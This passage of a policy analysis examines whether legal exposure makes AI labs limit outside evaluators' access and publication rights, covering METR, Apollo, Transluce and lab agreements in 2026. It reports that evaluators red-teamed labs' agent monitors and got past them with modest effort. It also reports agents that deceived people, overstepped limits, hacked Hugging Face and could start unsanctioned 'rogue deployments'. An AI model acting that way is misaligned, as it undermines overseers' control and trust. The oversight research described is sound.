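Charnock and colleagues reason similarly when they warn that voluntary assessments expose the labs that host them and shield those that refuse. An evaluator inside a lab is more likely than one outside to find something the lab doesn't want published, and what she learns could trigger reporting duties. METR's assessment, for example, publicly revealed a gap in Anthropic's monitoring. Another lab could have had the same gap without anyone outside knowing, and might have looked safer as a result.

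A lab that refuses access can still face some legal claims if an undiscovered flaw causes an accident. Refusal could also become harder to defend as more labs host evaluators, since an injured person could argue that a careful company would have hosted them too. The first labs to volunteer therefore bear the most risk, which would give labs some reason to join together or to wait for others to go first.

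Charnock and colleagues argue that labs should still bear some of the risk, because an assessment can't provide assurance unless it could turn up something embarrassing. They expect labs that volunteer to gain some reputation by showing how they respond to weaknesses, and suggest agreeing in advance how to handle redactions and court orders. These arrangements could lower L somewhat, but a contract between a lab and an evaluator does not bind a regulator or an injured person. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) went further and suggested legal safe harbors to encourage companies to disclose risks early.

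### Rivals are another reason to keep quiet

Labs could want to withhold findings even if they faced no legal risk. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that has evidence of a dangerous ability in its own AI. A public warning helps others defend themselves, such as by patching vulnerable software, but a competitor may also take it as a sign that the lab has made progress and speed up its own research. A lab with a valuable lead loses more when this happens, so in the model the most advanced labs warn the public least often.

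In Ding's numerical illustration, advanced labs publish 18% of their dangerous findings and other labs publish 28%. The competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the risk of an accident is slightly lower than it would be without any warnings. If a government raises the reward for reporting by enough, the published shares rise to 33% and 50%, but the competitor speeds up every time, and the risk becomes slightly higher than it would be without warnings. Keeping the original reward and adding a confidential channel to defenders works much better. Both kinds of lab then report almost a third of their findings, the competitor speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as it is without the channel.

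The evidence that competitors behave this way is thin. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That shows a lab reacting quickly to news of progress rather than to a safety warning. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding acknowledges that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

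Ding's model is about publication, but a lab with the same worry might also keep evaluators away from its newest AI systems, and a legal shield would do little to reassure it. In Ding's model, a safe harbor for labs that report is one of the outside rewards that can make competitors speed up, so a generous safe harbor could increase accident risk.

### Would lower penalties make labs careless?

The main objection to reducing L is that legal costs also give labs a reason to build safely. In the earlier example, a lab that expects an evaluator and has a 20% chance of a serious flaw faces an expected legal cost of 0.2 × 80 = 16, so it would spend 12 beforehand to remove the flaw. If the law halves L, the expected cost falls to 8, and legal risk alone no longer justifies the spending. Pfaff and Sanchirico report that in 1996 the legal scholar David Dana made this objection to immunity for environmental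 audits.

The objection is weaker when labs can refuse access. At L = 80, a lab choosing between full access and none keeps the evaluator out, so it never pays the 80 and has no reason to spend money avoiding it. Lowering L to 40 gets the evaluator in and raises the expected legal cost of her findings from zero to 8. A high penalty for what an evaluator finds encourages safer building only if the lab can't avoid the discovery. The objection is much stronger for labs that must accept evaluators, since they would get the discount without providing any extra access.

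The size of the discount also matters. In the example, the lab prefers full access once L falls below V, which is 50. Reducing L further, even to zero, would gain no more access and would further weaken the lab's reason to be careful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* likewise warns against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for certification. Evidence from environmental audits also seems to favor a limited discount, since Guerrero and Innes found that limited protections tended to reduce toxic pollution while sweeping immunity increased it.

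In theory, a government could encourage evaluation without giving up any deterrence. It could fine a lab that reports an evaluator's finding only what the lab would have expected to pay had it never looked, and keep the full penalty for flaws discovered in other ways. To set the lower fine, officials would have to estimate how often they would catch a flaw that no evaluator had reported. They have little evidence for that estimate, because no lab is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. They would also have to trust the reports, and Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm might disclose minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones. A regulator can reduce its own fines, but much of a lab's legal exposure comes from private lawsuits, where a discount would reduce compensation for people who were harmed.

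## Have labs granted less access as their legal duties have grown?

Labs granted more access as their new legal duties took effect, which suggests that legal costs did not dominate their decisions. Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an interface, often just before release. By November 2026, four labs had shown METR their most capable internal models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators work inside their offices. These labs might still have granted more access if they had faced less liability.

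| Period | Law and enforcement | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2025 | None of the four laws in force | Pre-release tests of OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-4 |
| August to December 2025 | EU duties begin; California enacts SB 53 | Apollo Research and the UK institute get less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| January to June 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | METR examines four labs' internal models and spends three weeks inside Anthropic |
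| July and August 2026 | The EU gains the power to fine labs | METR and Redwood Research test OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks and investigate the Hugging Face hack for six days |
| September and October 2026 | California subpoenas OpenAI | Amodei and Altman promise embedded evaluators; six METR employees get access at Anthropic |
| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | OpenAI announces agreements with four evaluators |
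| January 2027 | New York and Illinois laws take effect | Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are due to end |

### Short tests came before the laws

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has had outsiders test its unreleased models since GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI says more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries tested GPT-4o between March and June 2024. They tried versions from different stages of training, first through an internal tool and finally through the phone app. For GPT-5, outside teams examined more specialised risks, such as whether the model schemed, how well it could hack, and whether it could plan laboratory work.

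Before releasing its o3 model in April 2025, OpenAI gave early versions and the final candidates to METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the US and UK government institutes, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). But METR had less time to test o3 than it had for o1, an earlier model, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported.

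None of the four laws applied when METR tested o3, so they cannot explain why the test was rushed. Competition to release models is a more likely cause. So a short or shallow test in 2027 will not be evidence that legal exposure has made labs less willing to grant access, unless something else connects the test to the law.

### Evaluators enter the labs

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers one month at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, starting about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside a lab could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut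 down.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes incidents in which agents deceived people or overstepped their limits, including some that companies had privately reported to METR. A lab that feared liability would guard such records closely, so this sharing is better evidence against a strong chilling effect than model access would be. The evidence is still incomplete, since outsiders can't tell which incidents the companies didn't report.

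A member of Anthropic's staff separately initiated METR's three-week test of the company's monitoring systems, which also took place in March. A METR researcher played a misbehaving agent and got past the monitors with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

OpenAI allowed a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, as well as the instructions and settings of the monitor for its internal agents. The two also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They examined how much of the agents' activity the monitor covered and whether an agent could disable it, but did not assess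 changes OpenAI was already making. Their full 61-page report went to OpenAI's research and security staff.

METR publicly reported on 22 October that the pair had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. California had already served its subpoena over the Hugging Face hack, but the state's investigation did not stop METR from publishing the findings.

The investigation of the hack itself came closer to a dispute over liability. METR had publicly called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents, and OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on an assessment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they then worked at OpenAI for six days between 29 July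 and 16 August. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the evaluators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs.

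Some of the excluded matters bear on California's claim that OpenAI missed earlier warning signs. Legal caution could explain the exclusions, but so could the need to keep a hurried inquiry manageable. The second explanation fits OpenAI's conduct during the investigation slightly better, because OpenAI had planned only two days on site and then invited the evaluators back twice. On the last visit, it gave them more complete transcripts after they had pointed out gaps in the earlier ones.

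### The promises of September 2026

*Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reported that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, prompting loud calls for the US government to intervene. Amodei responded on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He promised to give evaluators desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures, and to let them publish key findings about risks, incidents and the access they had received, without editorial control by the company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the arrangement would be permanent.

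Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expressed support within hours. Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine ten days later, along with seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before findings are published.

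In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools, as it had promised. In early November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. NPR reported that the assessment alarmed some people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. Giving outsiders access can therefore cause political problems for a lab even without a lawsuit.

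A lab also takes a legal risk if it turns such a promise into formal policy. SB 53 makes large labs follow their published frameworks, so a firm commitment in a framework to admit evaluators would become enforceable. Charnock and colleagues quote the frameworks of three labs, all of which leave the lab some discretion. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". OpenAI's wording dates from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not create this caution, though it does give labs a reason to keep it. Altman made his promise on X, so failing to keep it would not in itself break the framework rule.

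### Do OpenAI's November agreements keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four partners on 16 November, the day California sued the company. Their access differs considerably:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. In the first stage they get selected models, training data, test results and records of behaviour that monitors flagged. They can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance.
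- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. It can use versions of the model saved during that run, along with transcripts and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities, but the first phase covers mainly this one run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.
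- Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations starts in early December. Transluce gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected tests and transcripts. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce can't publish results about the internal-only models.

Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

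Several critics said that OpenAI had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to back out of it quietly. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak, which may have biased him, but he had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack and knew what such work requires.

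OpenAI has not yet kept its promise of "employee-like" access, in the ordinary sense of the term. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. An employee may not see everything either, but Charnock and colleagues propose a fair standard, the access given to staff who do similar risk assessments. Those staff could ordinarily question a colleague without first involving the company's representatives. OpenAI could still keep the promise, since it and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

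According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He finds OpenAI's explanation plausible but worries that the company is retreating from Altman's stronger commitment. If the accord prompted the agreements, they are weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept the legal risks without a prior commitment to the government.

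### Labs under the same law behave differently

Five large American labs probably all fall under SB 53, but they differ greatly in how much outside scrutiny they accept. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade AI companies using public evidence and a survey. The winter 2025 edition came out before SB 53 took effect, and the summer 2026 edition came out after.

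| Lab | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Risk assessment grade, summer 2026 | Answered the survey | Named in METR's four-lab report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | D | F | D- | No | No |

Outside testing accounts for three of the six measures in the risk assessment grade. OpenAI led that category, partly because it worked with a varied group of outside testers. Meta's overall grade rose and xAI's fell after SB 53 began, although a large and uniform effect from the law should have moved the labs in the same direction. This comparison is rough because the overall grade covers much besides access, including military work and harm to users. The index also includes evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging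 Face hack and the promises that followed.

xAI's low grade may reflect a lack of safety staff rather than fear of lawsuits. The experts found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and a lab that does little safety work has few people to work with outside evaluators. xAI has not refused all outside testing. In May 2026 it agreed, along with Google and Microsoft, to give the US government early access to its models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

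European law doesn't offer a cleaner comparison, because the EU's rules also cover American labs that offer models there. Mistral, a French company, received the lowest overall grade in the index, but Anthropic has European customers too, so being subject to EU rules doesn't explain the difference between them.

### Few documented refusals and little testimony

The published accounts of these engagements do not describe a lab refusing or withdrawing access because of legal risk. This offers limited reassurance because refusals are hard to see. METR let companies leave its four-lab project without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. The report therefore names only the companies that stayed, and outsiders cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left.

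Transluce plans to publish what access it requested from OpenAI, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Measuring a chilling effect requires this kind of record, but Transluce's will cover only one evaluator at one lab and probably won't show why OpenAI declined a request.

Interviews with labs could reveal motives that contracts don't, but the available interviews mostly concern a related question. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies report on issues such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The researchers reviewed 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They also interviewed people at for-profit and non-profit developers. The interviews indicated that developers give low priority to disclosing some information,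 such as where their data came from and what their models cost, unless doing so helps to win users or satisfy a legal requirement.

In those interviews, legal duties appear as a reason to disclose more. Reuel and colleagues also mention a possible effect in the other direction. Developers have adopted model cards widely but other standard documentation less so, probably because they worry about revealing unlawful use of training data. That worry resembles the legal fear at issue here, although this explanation is an inference from earlier research and not something developers admitted.

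Neither point is strong evidence about evaluators' access. A company can disclose its electricity use without giving evaluators any access. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute because these concern dangers such as biological weapons. They also gathered their reports between July and October 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Researchers could learn more by asking the lab staff who negotiate with evaluators, and the labs' lawyers, which requests they turned down and why.

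Evaluators have been more candid than labs about deterrence. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. They say this affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR says it offered the silent exit partly to maintain good relationships with companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its assessment.

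These statements concern bad publicity as much as lawsuits, so they don't establish that legal exposure makes labs less willing to grant access. They do suggest that labs' reluctance can shape an evaluation even when no lab refuses, because an evaluator who expects reluctance can offer easier terms, which the lab then accepts. Some of the growth in access during 2026 may have depended on such terms. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy, advised on how to structure the four-lab project and negotiate its agreements.

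### Why the rise in access doesn't settle the question

Many things besides the law changed during 2026. The Hugging Face hack showed labs how much damage an undetected flaw could do, and the alarm in September made it more embarrassing for them to refuse evaluators. A lab hoping to go public also has reason to show investors that outsiders have checked its safety claims.

Expected regulation pushed in the same direction. Ough suggested that Amodei's plan might last because it could keep legislators away from the labs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation and voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. A lab may accept evaluators now to influence a future law or to make a harsher one seem unnecessary.

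The rule from the previous section shows how these pressures could hide a chilling effect. With the original numbers, a lab gained 6 from granting full access when the legal cost of a finding was 30 and the value of fixing a flaw was 50. Suppose a year of incidents raises the value of a fix to 110, while new laws and lawsuits raise the legal cost to 80. Full access is now worth 5 + 0.2 × (110 − 80) − 3 = 8, so the lab becomes more willing to admit evaluators, but without the increase in legal cost, full access would have been worth 18. At a lab with less to gain from access, losing 10 could have changed the decision. Nobody can observe what labs would have done in 2026 without the legal exposure.

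Legal exposure may also have encouraged some access, because a company under investigation can point to outside evaluators as a sign that it takes safety seriously. OpenAI must have negotiated its four agreements before the day California sued, but it had already received the state's subpoena, so it knew it might be sued when it signed. A serious legal threat therefore did not stop OpenAI from admitting evaluators, but it is unclear whether the threat made the company more willing to admit them or made it limit what they could see.

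Companies could have more than one motive for these limits. Internal messages and informal conversations could help someone suing the company, but they also contain trade secrets, personal information and half-formed ideas. OpenAI did give a commercial reason for one restriction in the Hugging Face investigation, citing intellectual property when it let the evaluators publish only thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

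The comparison of OpenAI before and after the subpoena is inconclusive. In the summer, evaluators read its internal code and interviewed about a dozen employees. In November, Apollo Research had to work from a list of approved contacts. That looks more restrictive, but the earlier interviews may have needed approval too, and METR gained access in November to records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The summer and November evaluators also had different jobs.

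SB 53 was also a fairly weak test of the claim that legal exposure makes labs less willing to grant access. Its penalties are small, and may have mattered little to labs compared with the damage from an accident or bad press. The lawsuits of late 2026 could do labs much more harm, but labs granted most of the access described here before those lawsuits.

The coming months will allow a better comparison because the New York and Illinois laws will be in force. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-lab assessment in late 2026. The absence of a company that took part in the first report would be the clearest sign yet of a withdrawal, but METR would need to say whether it had invited the company and what reason the company gave.

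## What do labs demand before findings are published?

During 2026, labs that admit outside evaluators largely stopped requiring them to get approval for their conclusions, but the labs can still have confidential evidence removed from a report. They say this keeps useful information from competitors, and most of the removals that outsiders know about fit that explanation. Legal exposure probably better explains a few narrower terms, such as limits on publishing what employees tell evaluators. This is an inference, because the labs' public explanations concern competitors and misuse, not legal exposure.

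### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals.

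The two sides discussed having lab employees observe embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both measures would make an assessment less useful, because staff may say less in front of a colleague and an evaluator who sees only one lab can't easily tell whether a problem is common to the industry. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the labs, told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. The overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

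All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the labs may have been concerned about more than trade secrets. Reuters notes that the companies could soon hold major share offerings. An offering would give them a commercial reason to protect trade secrets and a legal reason to worry about an evaluator's report that contradicted what they told investors.

Evaluators had already published terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter dated 18 September with more than 100 signatories. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. On publication and independence, they ask for:

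- full editorial control for evaluators, and no payment that depends on what they find
- narrower confidentiality agreements, so that evaluators can describe their methods, their access and the terms of the evaluation
- prompt and unfiltered communication with the lab's board
- publication of evidence as well as findings, subject only to a time-limited redaction process
- protection from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including retaliatory lawsuits

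The letter would let labs redact material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, individual privacy, security and public safety. A lab could not remove a passage because it was embarrassing or might help someone sue. It could still remove a lot by citing intellectual property, so the time limit may be the more important demand, since AI research moves quickly and a figure that would help a rival today may be harmless in a year.

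### Approval and advance copies

METR previously had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. It reviewed one part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on similar terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

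This is weak evidence that vetoes are harmless, because the public would never see a review that a lab had vetoed. A lab's demand for a veto also doesn't show why it wants one, since a veto could serve any motive, from protecting a trade secret to avoiding a lawsuit.

Jurkovic and colleagues began their work before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators in October, and expected later agreements to differ. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the METR team now working in its offices. The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the report either.

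| Agreement | Who controls publication | What the lab can remove or ask to remove | What the evaluator can disclose about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, older terms | Anthropic could veto the review | Any part | METR reported that Anthropic removed nothing |
| Four labs and METR, early 2026 | METR, though a lab could first leave silently | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
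| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | METR | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Apollo Research | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

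Labs have better grounds for asking to see a report in advance, because they can then correct errors, spot trade secrets and fix a weakness before attackers read about it. METR sent the four companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval, and made minor edits in response. Transluce must give OpenAI its report before release, and OpenAI includes "responsible disclosure periods" in its protocols for embedded assessments.

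An advance copy can reduce a lab's legal exposure even if the evaluator changes nothing in the report, because it gives the lab time to fix the flaw or correct a public claim that the report contradicts. However, it also establishes when the lab learned of the problem, which could trigger a reporting deadline.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The best-documented use of a redaction right is Anthropic's redaction of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was having evaluators "share evidence and reasoned conclusions".

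Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It gave the same reason to a UK House of Commons committee that asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused the request on 4 December and accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, arguing that commercial sensitivity could justify withholding the material from the public but not from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

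Anthropic's answer will be a modest test of its stated motive, because rivals would not see a confidential copy unless it leaked. If Anthropic refuses, it may distrust the committee's security or have some other reason for withholding the evidence.

The findings Anthropic left in METR's reports suggest that legal exposure was not its main concern. METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks of automating its own research under the same redaction right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

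In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

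Anthropic's best estimate was below two, so none of this shows that its public statement was false. But someone trying to prove that a lab misled the public would look for this kind of difference between its private and public wording. Anthropic could have hidden the difference by using its right to redact any non-public information, as a company mainly worried about lawsuits might have, but it did not.

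Redaction also protects a lab better against rivals than against courts. It keeps competitors from reading about a method and copying it, but the lab still has the full report, and a court may be able to demand it. Against lawsuits, removing a passage mainly helps by making it less likely that anyone will know to ask for it.

Still, the right METR describes covers any non-public information, so it is broader than Anthropic's stated concerns about misuse and competitors. Under that wording, Anthropic could remove an old incident report that would interest only a plaintiff, without having to claim that a competitor might benefit.

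OpenAI capped direct excerpts at thirty in the Hugging Face investigation. The company said this protected its intellectual property, but the cap could also have protected its legal position. Competitors can train their own models on a strong model's written reasoning, so limiting the quantity makes some commercial sense. But a numerical cap also excludes harmless passages, and excerpts showing that OpenAI had missed a warning would have been useful to California's lawyers.

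### Why the missing evidence matters

AI evaluation has few agreed methods, whereas in a mature field readers might accept an expert's conclusion without seeing the evidence because the expert followed one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or disprove. She argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on judgments they can't inspect.

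METR's assessment of Anthropic supports her argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. An outside expert might have interpreted the evidence differently but could not see it.

Labs can show evidence to an outside evaluator without publishing it. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, so METR could comment on the redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator who reads both versions can tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable without revealing what was removed.

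OpenAI will let Transluce send its complete findings, including any withheld from the public, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over redactions to the committee. A lab concerned only with legal exposure would probably avoid this arrangement, because it could help a plaintiff prove that senior people knew about a danger.

METR proposed in an earlier note that labs share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. In the same note, METR acknowledged that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks.

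### Whether readers learn that something is missing

A notice that material was redacted usually gives rivals little they can use, so a lab that only wanted to protect trade secrets would have few reasons to oppose one. Labs have accepted such notices in each of the recent agreements, which suggests that hiding the redactions was not their main aim.

METR's notices about removed material have become more informative. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgment subjective. METR acknowledges that companies also removed some interesting details supporting its key claims, and that the report doesn't mention those removals. In its later assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some removals were hard to describe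 without revealing the confidential information.

Apollo Research secured a broader right to explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls this freedom "an essential part" of the pilot. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rules out reputation as an official reason, but OpenAI may still request a redaction if an unfavourable finding also contains confidential information.

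Even a good redaction notice can fail to reveal what a lab removed for fear of legal exposure. Suppose an evaluator finds an email proving that an executive read in March that a monitor was faulty and postponed the repair until September. The email is strong evidence of what the lab knew, but it may add nothing to the evaluator's conclusion that the monitor was faulty. If the lab removes it, the evaluator can truthfully say that the conclusions did not depend on redacted information. A notice would be more useful to anyone studying labs' motives if it gave the subject of every removal and the lab's stated reason for it.

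### Leaving before publication

Companies in the four-lab project could already redact any non-public information about themselves, so they didn't need the right to withdraw silently to protect trade secrets. Withdrawing also let a company avoid appearing in a critical report at all. Concern about reputation or legal exposure therefore explains the exit clause better than commercial secrecy does, though the clause doesn't show which of those two concerns was behind it.

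It is also possible that no lab demanded the clause. METR offered it partly because its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, so it may have conceded something they would not have insisted on.

A lab can less easily drop an evaluation quietly once it has announced it. OpenAI named its four partners in November, before Transluce had started work, and people would ask questions if Transluce's report never appeared. OpenAI could more easily drop the fuller assessment that it and Transluce intend to begin in early 2027. Observers might then have trouble telling whether OpenAI was reacting to bad findings or had changed its plans for ordinary reasons.

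### Employees' remarks and unreleased models

Apollo Research agreed not to publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Legal exposure best explains this term. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

An engineer might tell Apollo that her manager ignored repeated complaints about a monitor. That remark could be very useful to someone suing OpenAI, who would learn whom to question and what to ask. It would reveal no training method and be of little use to a hacker. OpenAI can already request redactions of confidential information, so it doesn't need the attestation rule to protect trade secrets.

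A company could also want the rule for accuracy, because employees misremember events and sometimes speak about things they don't know well. The rule still leaves OpenAI with some legal risk, because a formal attestation is a considered statement by the company. If an attestation about catastrophic risk turned out to be misleading, OpenAI might have to defend it under SB 53. Its lawyers may therefore recommend declining some attestations even when the employee was right. Apollo could provide rare evidence about legal caution by publishing how many attestations OpenAI declined and on what subjects.

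OpenAI's reason for barring Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models is harder to determine. Secrecy from competitors would explain a ban on details of an unreleased model's abilities, but this ban covers all of Transluce's results on these models, including evidence of deception that would give a rival no technical help. METR's four-lab report shows that an evaluator can publish conclusions about internal models without exposing each company's secrets. OpenAI also has a legal reason for caution, since California is suing it over a hack in which an unreleased model took part. Or it may just have wanted an easy rule for a six-week pilot.

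### What evaluators choose not to say

Evaluators also impose their own limits on sharing information. As of February 2026, METR sorted its information into six levels of confidentiality, and the highest covered unreleased models, including which company had provided them. Only the researchers directly involved knew these details, and they referred to each model by an animal codename. METR warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information.

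These precautions protect trade secrets and help METR win access. METR also tells its staff not to comment on labs based on non-public information. An evaluator who knew from such information that a lab's public claim was doubtful could not correct it in an interview and would have to wait for an official report. OpenAI's protocols include "cool off periods" for assessors, probably for fear that they will carry secrets from one lab to another.

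METR's concern for its relationships with the companies influenced its choices beyond what any written clause required. METR says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions in the four-lab project and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies' abilities or safety. Such comparisons would help customers, regulators and plaintiffs identify the lab with the weakest safeguards, so avoiding them protected the companies from embarrassment and legal exposure. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future assessments.

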